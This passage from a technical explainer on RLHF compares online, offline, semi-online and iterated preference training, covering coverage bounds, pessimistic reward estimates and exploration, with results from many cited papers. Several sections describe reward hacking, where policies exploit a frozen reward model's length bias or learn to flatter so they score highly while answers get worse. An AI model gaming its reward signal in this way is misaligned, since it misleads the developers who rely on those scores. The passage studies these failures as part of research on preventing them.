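To test whether the online policy did better because it trained on a wider range of answers, the team saved all the labelled pairs from an online run and trained offline policies on them in random order. This helped very little on most of the datasets. Training on the same pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run, so the order made the difference. Only heavy shuffling hurt performance. An answer seems to be most useful for training around the time the policy would write it.

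Better answers in the dataset didn't help much either. Offline policies improved only slightly on the starting policy when they were trained on pairs of very good answers, written by finished online policies and labeled by the gold model. Datasets worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy, which makes the first steps of offline training close to on-policy.

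Some results weaken the case against coverage as the explanation, though. Shuffled online pairs nearly closed the gap on the Chatbot Arena data, and also when the team replaced IPO with a simpler loss that only makes the preferred answer more likely. As the policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online pairs narrowed on two of three datasets. Order may therefore matter partly because the models are small and the loss contrasts two answers. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly with size, and changing the loss removed it only on the Chatbot Arena data.

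A policy trained this way can also judge pairs of answers, by picking whichever answer has gained more probability since the start of training. Offline policies agreed with the gold model on 60% to 70% of the pairs in the dataset. Online policies agreed on slightly under half, no better than guessing, even though they wrote better answers.

This is possible because a policy can rank two answers correctly while making both rarer. Suppose the starting policy writes the preferred and rejected answers 2% of the time each, and training reduces these rates to 1% and 0.2%. The preferred answer has lost less, so the policy ranks the pair correctly, but 2.8% of its output has moved to other answers that may be worse than both. In the experiments, the probability of the preferred answers fell during every kind of training, and it fell most in the offline runs. On-policy sampling limits any shift to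 worse answers, because if bad answers become common, they soon appear in the pairs that the frozen model judges.

### How recent do the answers have to be?

Continuous sampling is awkward for large models because training has to wait for the latest policy to write its answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested a compromise they call semi-online training, in which the answers come from a copy of the policy that developers update only every few training steps. Updating the copy after every step gives online training, and never updating it gives offline training on the starting policy's answers.

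The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. A frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The team also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. In separate runs on maths problems, a program replaced the reward model and checked each final answer against a known solution.

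| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 39.4% | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 61.1% | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 62.8% | 50.4 | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 59.1% | 54.3 | 58.1% |

Updating the copy every 5 steps gave 58.5% on AlpacaEval and 49.8 on Arena-Hard, two tests of general instruction following, judged here by GPT-4o. In the maths runs, updating it only every 100 steps still gave 58.9%. So the answers have to come from a fairly recent policy, but it need not be the latest. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling is harmless.

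The gap between offline and online DPO on AlpacaEval is far larger than the standard errors of about 1.5 points, though its exact size depends on the judge. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, the win rates were 53.2% for offline DPO and 83.1% for online DPO.

In the maths experiments, the checking program had the correct solution, so it could reject a wrong answer of a kind the policy had never written before, much as a fresh label would. In the chat experiments, the reward model had no such reference, and the policy exploited its known bias towards long answers. The policy's answers generally grew longer during online and semi-online training. Because Lanchantin and colleagues knew about the bias, they adjusted the scores for length when choosing which version of each policy to keep, but this did not make the reward model itself any less biased.

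Training on chat prompts alone also lowered the policy's accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and maths prompts, with the reward model scoring the chat answers and the program checking the maths, gave an accuracy of 57.3%. The AlpacaEval win rate was slightly higher than with chat prompts alone.

### Why can this help without new information?

A frozen reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond what was in its training data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) supports this point with the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that passing data through a model can lose information about their source but cannot add any. The paper also proves that, under idealised conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to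 the comparisons. The main condition is that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of scores.

In practice, online and offline training give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO both online and offline with the same starting model, comparisons and training settings. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model fitted to the same comparisons picked the best and the worst. The online policies' win rates were 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed about the same when the team used only part of the dataset. A round of online training also improved policies that had already finished offline training.

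One explanation is that judging may be easier to learn than writing. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze, where checking a route only means confirming that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, but finding one means knowing which way to turn at every point. If preferences follow a fairly simple rule, a few thousand comparisons may be enough to learn the rule but too few to learn directly how to write answers that satisfy it. On-policy sampling then turns the rule into a policy by trial and error, which takes computation but no more human judgements.

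Suppose every answer in the dataset contains one, two or three mistakes, and people always prefer the answer with fewer. A reward model that learns to count mistakes will give its highest score to an answer with none, although nobody has compared such an answer. DPO on the fixed pairs makes answers with one mistake more likely relative to answers with two, but the pairs include no perfect answers for it to train on. If the policy sometimes writes a perfect answer, on-policy sampling lets the reward model pick it out. But the reward model would also pick out an answer whose mistakes it fails to detect.

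Several results fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Separate reward models also predicted held-out comparisons better than the implicit rewards of DPO policies trained from the same starting model on the same data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for on-policy sampling barely changed the win rate, so the benefit didn't come merely from more training examples.

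Swamy and colleagues also tested two cases in which judging a summary should be about as hard as writing one. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and online training raised the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the score measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with a particular human-written summary. To judge well by that score, a model would have to know the human-written summary, and then it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement in this case.

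These tests support the hypothesis but do not settle it. There are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset of the same size covers them better, and better coverage could also explain a smaller gap. The team says only that it found less evidence against the hypothesis than against the others. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should disappear with enough comparisons, because the data would then directly determine how to write good answers.

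### A better policy with the same reward model

Online training cannot correct the reward model's errors in these experiments, because the reward model is frozen. When an online policy beats an offline one, it does so by making better use of the reward model's scores. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the online policies were still better than the offline ones, although the frozen preference model agreed with the gold model less and less often as the online policy moved away from the original data.

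In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe a method they call online iterative RLHF, where this is easy to overlook because the dataset grows. In each of three rounds, the current policy wrote several answers to each of 20,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst answers, and the team added these pairs to the dataset. DPO then trained the policy on all the pairs collected so far.

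The same reward model labelled the pairs in all three rounds. The team had trained it beforehand on public preference datasets because new human feedback was too expensive. A new reward model fitted to the added pairs would learn to reproduce the old one's choices, including the wrong ones. The answers were on-policy, but no person judged them during training.

Iterative DPO still outperformed offline DPO. The starting model scored 10.2% on AlpacaEval 2, offline DPO raised this to 22.5%, and iterative DPO raised it to 31.3%. On Arena-Hard, the starting model scored 5.6, offline DPO 22.4 and iterative DPO 29.1. Dong and colleagues suggest that using a reward model's labels helps because reward models usually generalise better than policies. Swamy and colleagues give a similar explanation.

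The reward model's errors also remained. It scored longer answers slightly higher, with an average correlation of 0.06 between length and score. This was weaker than the 0.19 of another reward model the team examined, but the trained policy still wrote much longer answers than the starting one. The team then subtracted a length penalty from the score. As in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, this fix relied on people already knowing about the error, so it would not have removed a bias that nobody had thought to look for.

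Dong and colleagues were able to raise the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.8%, but performance on academic tests fell significantly when they did. They used human evaluation on randomly chosen prompts to decide which model to present. Those judgements were new evidence about the policy's answers, but they affected only the choice of policy, not the scores used in training.

### How well do the comparisons cover the policy's answers?

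On-policy sampling works best when the reward model is accurate on the answers that the policy comes to write. Coverage can be defined precisely, which makes it possible to prove when a fixed dataset is enough. Let μ(y | x) be the probability that the source of the dataset's answers gives answer y to prompt x, and let π be the trained policy. Then let

C = the largest value of π(y | x) / μ(y | x) over all prompts and answers

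If C is 10, the policy writes no answer more than ten times as often as the source did. The policy's average error then has a limit, because

average squared error on π's answers ≤ C × average squared error on μ's answers

This follows from weighting each squared error by π/μ, which is never more than C.

In the earlier example, one answer in 10,000 begins with praise, and the reward model scores such answers 5 points too high. If all its other scores are right, its average squared error on the original answers is 25/10,000, or 0.0025, which looks excellent. After training with β at 0.5, answers that begin with praise make up 69% of the output, so C is about 6,900 and the average squared error is 17.2. Best-of-100 sampling can make an answer at most 100 times as common, so no more than 1% of its output would begin with praise.

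Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used this ratio to explain why RLHF with a frozen reward model can do better than DPO. They assumed that the dataset's answers come from the starting policy and defined two conditions:

- Global coverage means that a single limit C holds for every policy that training could produce.
- Local coverage means that a limit holds only for policies within a given KL divergence of the starting policy.

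Let ε be the average squared error of the scores on the dataset's answers. With global coverage, the DPO policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times C√ε, but DPO has no such guarantee without it. For example, suppose the starting policy produces each of two equally good answers half the time and never produces a third. DPO learns implicit rewards for the first two that are both 0.05 too low, a tiny error. With β at 0.5, each answer's probability is then 0.5 × e^(−0.1), or about 45%. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which may be terrible.

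RLHF avoids this outcome because it measures the KL divergence on answers from the current policy, so the penalty becomes infinite as soon as the policy generates the third answer. Song and colleagues proved that RLHF needs only local coverage if the reward model's scores are bounded. Its shortfall is then at most proportional to √ε times the local coverage limit, which is never larger than the global one.

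The local limit can still be very large. The policy that flatters in 69% of its answers has a KL divergence of only 5.7 from the starting policy, but any KL limit that permits it also permits a ratio of 6,900. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio can grow exponentially with the KL divergence, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee good answers.

HyPO trains on fixed comparisons with DPO and uses the policy's new answers only to measure the KL divergence, so no reward model scores them. In a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, adding this measurement to DPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger one. Some of the advantage of on-policy sampling therefore comes from limiting the KL divergence. This can't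 explain all of it, since HyPO still had lower win rates than standard RLHF, and Swamy and colleagues found a gap even when their online and offline methods used the same kind of KL control.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, proved a guarantee for DPO, IPO and similar methods that appears to need less coverage. The dataset only has to cover the answers of the best policy that the method could learn, π*. If the trained policy's loss is within ε of the lowest possible, then

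average KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R / 2) × Cε/c

In this formula, ε is an error in the loss rather than in the scores, and C compares errors on π*'s answers with errors on the dataset's. The constant c measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while DPO's loss flattens out when one answer scores far above the other. IPO should therefore do better in theory, and it did in the team's summarisation experiments.

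This result doesn't contradict Song and colleagues because Agarwal and colleagues assume that no answer's log-probability is further than R/4 from zero, either under the trained policies or under the policy used as a baseline. This excludes answers that the starting policy never writes. If the baseline is the starting policy, the assumption implies global coverage with a limit of e^(R/2). But a paragraph can easily have a log-probability of −100, which makes R at least 400 and e^R enormous. The formula helps show which design choices matter, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how many comparisons a developer needs.

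### Choosing the safer answer

A developer can account for differences in coverage between answers. Suppose answer P has an estimated value of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1, based on many comparisons, and answer Q has an estimated value of 1.5 with a standard error of 1.0, based on only four. A greedy rule chooses the answer with the highest estimate, which is Q. A pessimistic rule first subtracts a margin for uncertainty. With a margin of one standard error, P scores 0.9 and Q scores 0.5, so the pessimistic rule chooses P.

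| Rule | Value used for P | Value used for Q | Choice | Outcome if Q is truly worth 0 | Outcome if Q is truly worth 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.0 | 1.5 | Q | 0 | 2.0 |
| Pessimistic | 0.9 | 0.5 | P | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With only these two answers, pessimism isn't obviously better. If the errors are normal and the estimates are unbiased, Q has a 69% chance of being the better answer. The case for pessimism is stronger when there are many answers like Q, because the highest of their estimates is probably too high. Suppose there are 100 such answers, all truly worth 0.5. The highest estimate will average about 3.0, and a greedy rule will choose that answer over P. Subtracting one standard error still leaves 2.0, so a pessimistic rule with that margin makes the same mistake. Subtracting three usually prevents it, because the highest estimate falls to about zero while P's falls only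 to 0.7. The margin has to grow with the number of answers being compared.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed both rules for reward models that compute a score as θ · φ(y), the weighted sum of an answer's features from an earlier section. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit becomes accurate as comparisons accumulate, but only for combinations of features on which the compared answers differ. That is why, in the earlier example, the first comparison could not separate correctness from confidence. The pessimistic score is

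θ · φ(y) − m × √(φ(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(y))

where Σ records how much the compared answers differed in each combination of features. The square root is large for an answer with features that the comparisons barely tested. The multiplier m shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues proved that in one case with only four possible answers, the greedy rule loses at least 0.1 on average, regardless of the number of comparisons, n. In the same case, the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with high probability.

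More data may not help the greedy rule, because the extra comparisons can be between answers that don't affect its choice. Suppose an answer is truly one point worse than its main rival, and the dataset compares the two only once. The worse answer wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fit gives it the highest score allowed, and the greedy rule chooses it. The average loss is 0.27 points, and adding a million comparisons between other answers would not reduce it.

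The guarantee for pessimism also needs coverage, but only of the best policy's answers. If the comparisons cover those answers well, the pessimistic rule does almost as well as the best policy. Otherwise, it can still nearly match any other policy whose answers the comparisons cover.

### Practical forms of caution

The margin in Zhu and colleagues' formula is hard to compute for a neural network whose features change during training, so developers use substitutes. The most common is the KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a justification for this penalty because it keeps the policy close to answers that the dataset covers.

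But the penalty doesn't depend on how uncertain a score is. If the starting policy writes P and Q equally often, then after training with β at 0.5 the policy chooses Q 73% of the time. A penalty ten times larger reduces this to just over half, but P never becomes the more common answer, however large the penalty. With the pessimistic scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and β at 0.5, the policy would choose P 69% of the time. The penalty is a good substitute for pessimism only when the answers that the starting policy rarely writes are also the ones that people have rarely compared. This is more likely if the dataset came from the starting policy. Song and colleagues suspect that a KL penalty is too weak to provide the full guarantee of pessimism.

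Early stopping has a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as a limit on which policies training can reach, because a model's parameters can move only so far in a given number of steps.

An ensemble gives a more direct estimate of uncertainty. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting points, and lowers the score of any answer they disagree on. This can remove errors that differ from one model to the next, like the accidental high scores for the outer room in McKinney and colleagues' experiment, but it does much less about errors that the models share.

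In the earlier example, the dataset contained only answers of up to 100 words, and longer answers were better over that range. Five reward models might all learn that quality rises with length, adding between 2.9 and 3.1 points per 100 words. They would give a 400-word answer between 11.6 and 12.4 points, although its true quality is zero. Even the lowest score is far too high, and the close agreement makes it look reliable. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Swamy and colleagues cite, states the paper's conclusion that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

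Reward distillation addresses a different weakness, DPO's tendency to become overconfident. If A won the only comparison between A and B in the dataset, DPO can always improve its fit by widening A's lead, just as a batch fit gives an unbeaten chess player an infinite rating. Distillation trains the policy to match the lead that a reward model gives A, so A's odds against B stop rising once they reflect that lead. A developer can add pessimism by using several reward models and choosing a policy that does reasonably well even under the least favourable one. Swamy and colleagues class a 2024 distillation method by Fisch and colleagues as offline pessimism. The policy still inherits any error that all the reward models share.

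### What caution leaves undiscovered

If Q is truly worth 2.0, the pessimistic rule loses one point every time it chooses P. Further training can't correct this, because the dataset will always contain the same four comparisons involving Q, so the estimate will stay at 1.5 and the standard error at 1.0. On-policy sampling doesn't help either, because it adds no new labels.

The greedy rule doesn't correct its estimates either. If Q is worth 0, the policy keeps writing it. The pessimistic rule avoids this loss but leaves the estimate of 1.5 uncorrected. Both rules would benefit from having people compare Q with P. Q should win about 73% of those comparisons if it is worth 2.0, and about 27% if it is worth 0. About forty comparisons would usually be enough to tell which value is right.

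## What is gained by collecting new comparisons during training?

Forty new comparisons between P and Q have no effect until the developer uses them to update the reward model. The developer can add them to the old comparisons and periodically refit the reward model to the full set, as Ziegler and colleagues did 19 times in a single training run. Alternatively, the developer can adjust the existing reward model after each new batch, much as Elo adjusts ratings after each game. Both methods can lower the score of an overrated answer, but they differ in how much computation they need and in how well they preserve what the model learned from the old comparisons.

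### Refitting and adjusting

Refitting the reward model on all the comparisons so far takes more computation as they accumulate. If people make 1,000 new comparisons in each of 100 rounds, the last refit uses 100,000 of them, and all the refits together process about 5 million. Updating the model in each round with only the new comparisons processes 100,000 in total.

The method that takes less compute can make the reward model less accurate on earlier comparisons. In the earlier example about length, true quality was 4x − x², where x is the number of words in hundreds, and the reward model had learned 3x from short answers. Suppose the old comparisons were between 20-word and 80-word answers, for which 3x gives the correct difference in quality. The policy now writes answers of 300 and 400 words for people to compare. The reward model gives the longer answer a 95% chance of winning, but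 people prefer it only 5% of the time.

Suppose the reward model is ax + bx², which can learn a curve, and starts at a = 3 and b = 0. The two new answers differ by 1 in x and by 7 in x², so gradient steps on the new comparisons lower b seven times as fast as a. The steps stop when the model gets the new pair right, at a = 2.88 and b = −0.84.

| Reward model | Chance that 300 words beats 400 | Chance that 80 words beats 20 | Best length |
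|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen: 3x | 5% | 86% | No limit |
| Adjusted on the new pair only: 2.88x − 0.84x² | 95% | 77% | 171 words |
| Refitted to both pairs: 4x − x² | 95% | 86% | 200 words |
| True value | 95% | 86% | 200 words |

The adjustment removes the dangerous error but also spoils a correct prediction about short answers. Mixing some old comparisons into each new batch would reduce the damage, but it would use up some of the computation saved.

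Updating a reward model frequently has little value without new judgements. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tested continually updating the last part of a reward model during training, using labels derived from the original reward model's scores. This worked better than leaving the reward model unchanged, but the improvement was quite limited, which the paper attributes to the source of the labels.

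### A one-pass update that remembers

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, propose an update that costs the same in every round and retains much of what a refit would know. They keep the embedding φ fixed and learn only the weights θ. Let z be the first answer's embedding minus the second's, and let y be 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if it loses. Each comparison changes the weights to

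θ − η H⁻¹ (σ(θ · z) − y) z

where η is a step size. (A further step brings the weights back if they leave an allowed range.) Without H⁻¹, this would be the Elo rule for shared weights, since σ(θ · z) − y is the predicted result minus the actual one. H is a matrix that keeps a running total of how much the comparisons so far have revealed about each combination of weights. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step small for combinations that old comparisons have already settled and larger for those they have barely tested.

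In the length example, many comparisons between 20-word and 80-word answers fix the sum a + b at 3. The one-pass update therefore leaves the sum almost unchanged and raises a by about as much as it lowers b. The result is 4x − x², the same as from the refit, even though the method has discarded the old comparisons.

Li and colleagues calculate that refitting at round t takes time proportional to t log t and storage proportional to t, while the one-pass update takes constant time and storage. Their guarantee assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the true score is a weighted sum of the fixed features. Under these assumptions, the true weights stay within a known distance of the estimates in every round, with a probability the developer can choose. This distance grows with the square root of the number of features and only with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

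This bound is tighter than earlier ones for refitting by a factor of at least √κ, where κ is large if some comparisons can be very one-sided. When scores can differ by up to 5 points, κ is about 150 and the factor is about 12. This factor compares proven bounds, so it doesn't show that refitting makes errors 12 times as large.

In practice the two methods were about equally accurate. Each chose 6,400 comparisons from an existing dataset. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the one-pass method predicted 70.4% of held-out comparisons correctly after about 1,500 seconds of training, against 69.8% after about 5,000 seconds for the standard fit. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 67.1% and 67.3%, and the time saving was similar. For 4,096 features H has almost 17 million entries, so the practical version uses a rough substitute that the guarantee doesn't cover. Because the labels were collected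 beforehand, these figures also don't show whether the method can correct a policy that has begun to exploit its reward model.

### The same number of comparisons, from better answers

Anthropic ran an early large-scale test of collecting new comparisons from real people during training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained policies using one of the two reward models. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the model not used for training gave the policies lower scores than the other did. The team suspected that the cause was a shortage of comparisons between very good answers.

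To address this, they had crowdworkers talk to the best policy so far and compare its answers. They added these comparisons to the existing ones and trained a new reward model and policy, repeating the process roughly every week. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they deployed several snapshots of the policy at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the original dataset. But the new policy used about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled experiment. One policy used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used the same number, with about a third each from the original dataset, answers picked by best-of-n sampling, and the online policies. Both policies had 52 billion parameters, and everything else was the same. Crowdworkers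 again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

A larger dataset or better tuning can't explain that result. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the online policies, because best-of-n sampling also supplied better answers to compare. It is still good evidence that a fixed number of human judgements is more useful when some of them concern answers close to those the policy will eventually write.

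Even with the new labels, the final reward model made errors. It correctly predicted 74% of held-out comparisons from the original data, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from the online policies, so better answers were harder to tell apart. Crowdworkers' ratings of the online policies still didn't match the reward model's predictions.

What labellers are asked also matters. An earlier policy trained by Bai and colleagues recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the dataset showed what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Collecting more comparisons in the same way wouldn't have filled that gap. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best answer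 instead.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of a similar cycle in which people asked agents to build towers. It leaves open how best to interleave training with collecting feedback.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied that question in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. They then trained a new reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters on the labels, and a policy with 410 million parameters on that reward model's scores.

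In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences, provided that each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed. Gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained in every version.

The team compared three ways to choose the reward model's training data: only the latest round's comparisons, an equally large sample from all rounds, or everything collected so far. Using everything worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Over four rounds, this meant training on 10,000 comparisons, counting repeats, rather than 4,000, because earlier data was reused and the first round's comparisons were used four times.

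The reward model that used only the latest round's comparisons also prevented the collapse, although it had no more data than the first round's reward model. Newer answers therefore helped even when the dataset was no larger. It is less clear how much of pooling's extra advantage came from having more data, because no version collected all 4,000 comparisons at the start.

Averaging the scores or the weights of reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling when the models were small. With 160 million parameters, some combinations of reward models nearly matched pooling by the fourth round.

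### A corrected score and an uncorrected policy

Starting each round from the original policy throws away earlier policy training. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's policy, but this usually did badly. After the policy overoptimised in the second round, its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though each round used a new reward model. Starting from a blend of the previous round's final policy and the policy that round had started from gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most didn't recover.

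A better reward model can fail to correct the policy because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy writes. Suppose a policy flatters so often that only one answer in 10,000 is ordinary. A batch of 256 answers then contains an ordinary one about 2.5% of the time. In the other batches, every answer flatters, so the corrected reward model has nothing better to reinforce. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to this kind of lost variety. The KL penalty didn't help, because it was very small and, in these runs, measured distance from the policy at the start of the round, which was already overoptimised.

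When a policy has been overrated, both its score and the behaviour that the old score encouraged need correcting, whereas in chess only the rating does. Returning to the original policy is a crude way to correct the behaviour, but it was the most reliable one in these experiments.

There is also no general guarantee that repeated refits will converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model "performatively stable" if training a policy on it, and then refitting it to judgements of that policy's answers, gives back the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees that repeated refitting converges to such a model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. Policy training often violates this condition. For example, with β at 0.1, raising one answer's score by a point multiplies its odds under the ideal policy by about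 22,000.

### Updating after every 64 choices

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind shortened the cycle much further in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They compared four training methods using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy, reward models of about the same size, and up to 200,000 prompts. The simulated judge was a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

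| Method | Answers that the judge compares | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy's | One fit | One training run |
| Periodic | The latest policy's | New fit to all choices after every 25,600 | New run from the starting policy each time |
| Online | The current policy's | Adjusted after every 64 choices | Adjusted after every 64 choices |
| Uncertainty-guided | The current policy's, picked to be informative | As for online, plus a measure of uncertainty | As for online |

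The online reward model takes a gradient step on the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood of the 64 new choices, so its update is a close relative of Elo's. The policy then compares pairs of its own answers. It changes the log-probability of answer Y, paired with Y′, in proportion to

p(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε

where p comes from the updated reward model. A separate penalty keeps the policy near a running average of its recent versions.

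Without the small positive number ε, which the team calls an affirmative nudge, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse and going back to an earlier policy avoided it, but both gave worse results than adding ε. The collapse may happen because, without ε, the policy is pushed away from one of its answers as hard as towards the other. If Y beats Y′ with probability 0.8, for example, the two signals are +0.3 and −0.3. As with DPO, the lost probability can end up on answers worse than both. Setting ε to 0.05 changes the signals to +0.35 and −0.25, which gives a net push towards answers that the policy already writes.

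All three methods with fresh labels beat offline training, and the uncertainty-guided one did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

The paper also projects that the uncertainty-guided method would need only a million choices to match the offline method with a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation and deserves much less confidence than the 10-fold gain measured at 20,000 choices. The team fitted a curve of the form 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b) to each method's win rates, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants, then extended the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of choices tested. For the gain to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the uncertainty-guided method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain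 at a million choices would be about 230-fold.

### What the tenfold gain includes

Fresh labels are only one of the differences between the offline and uncertainty-guided methods. The online methods also train the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, while the offline method uses random pairs, and only the online methods use the nudge. Asghari and colleagues developed each method separately by trial and error. They gave offline training one advantage by keeping the version of the policy that the judge most preferred on a set of test prompts.

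Comparing offline with periodic training comes closer to isolating the effect of fresh labels, because both use the same update rules and start from the same models. Periodic training did better. Comparing online with uncertainty-guided training isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen fairly well. The uncertainty-guided reward model also has a more complex final layer, but the team found that this layer didn't help the other methods.

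The judge is easier to model than real labellers because it turns its scores into choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward models also assume. Real preferences can form cycles, and real labellers disagree with one another and change their minds. The same judge also measured the final win rates, so a policy that learned the judge's errors would be counted as a success. Win rates also don't show whether an incrementally adjusted reward model became less accurate on earlier comparisons, only that any such loss didn't prevent the gain.

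### Answers that the policy stops writing

New comparisons correct overrated answers much more readily than underrated ones. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers are of a kind that the reward model wrongly scores 2 points above the rest. With β at 0.5, training makes them 36% of the output. If people then compare 1,000 pairs of the policy's answers, about 710 of the 2,000 answers are of this kind, and the error is easy to see. If the reward model instead scores this kind 2 points below the rest, although they are better, training reduces them to about 0.02% of the output, and 1,000 comparisons will probably include none.

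An underrated chess player still plays and wins games, which corrects the rating, but an underrated answer is rarely compared because the policy has learned not to write it. Comparisons between other answers may raise its score if they involve the same features, but this is not guaranteed. A reward model can therefore be performatively stable and still be wrong about answers that the policy no longer gives. Avoiding this requires exploration, which means deliberately collecting comparisons for the information they might provide.

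New comparisons can still miss the best answer, even if the method is optimistic about untested answers. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies value-incentivised preference optimisation, which favours reward models under which the best policy would do well. In its example, answer A is worth 1, answers B and C are worth 0, and the policy starts by writing each a third of the time. The first comparison has a 4/9 chance of leaving out A. The method may then favour B and C because they haven't been compared with A. Both answers in each pair come from the current policy, so it keeps comparing B with C and collects no data about A.

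Li and Yan proved that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a point below the best one for e^(m/β)/2 rounds, where m is the highest score the method allows. When m is 5, that is about 11,000 rounds for β = 0.5 and over 240 million for β = 0.25.

Comparing each new answer with one from the starting policy can also fail. Suppose the starting policy nearly always writes an answer worth 0, and two rarer answers are worth 10 and 8. Both would beat the usual answer more than 99.9% of the time. Even the weaker of the two would lose only about once in 3,000 comparisons, so finding out which is better would take thousands of judgements. Comparing the two directly would take far fewer, because the better one would win 88% of the time.

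Li and Yan's solution is to compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, which improves as training goes on. They prove that the total shortfall over T rounds then grows no faster than about T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to the square root of T when β is small. The proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, and the bound grows with the square of the list's length. A language model can write an enormous number of answers, so the result is more useful for choosing pairs than for predicting how many labels a developer needs.

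Asghari and colleagues used a more practical form of exploration, guided by uncertainty. They add 100 small networks to the reward model, sample 16 answers to each prompt from the policy, and send the judge the pair on which the networks' predictions differ most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral," while the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

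This method can pick only from the answers it has. A kind of answer that makes up 0.02% of the policy's output will appear among 16 answers about 0.3% of the time. As with any ensemble, the networks may also make the same error.

Exploration has a drawback when the judges are customers, because they have to read the experimental answers. Li and colleagues therefore suggest a different rule for systems already in use. The first answer has the highest score, and the second must also score well but differ enough from the first to make the comparison informative.

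### What developers disclose

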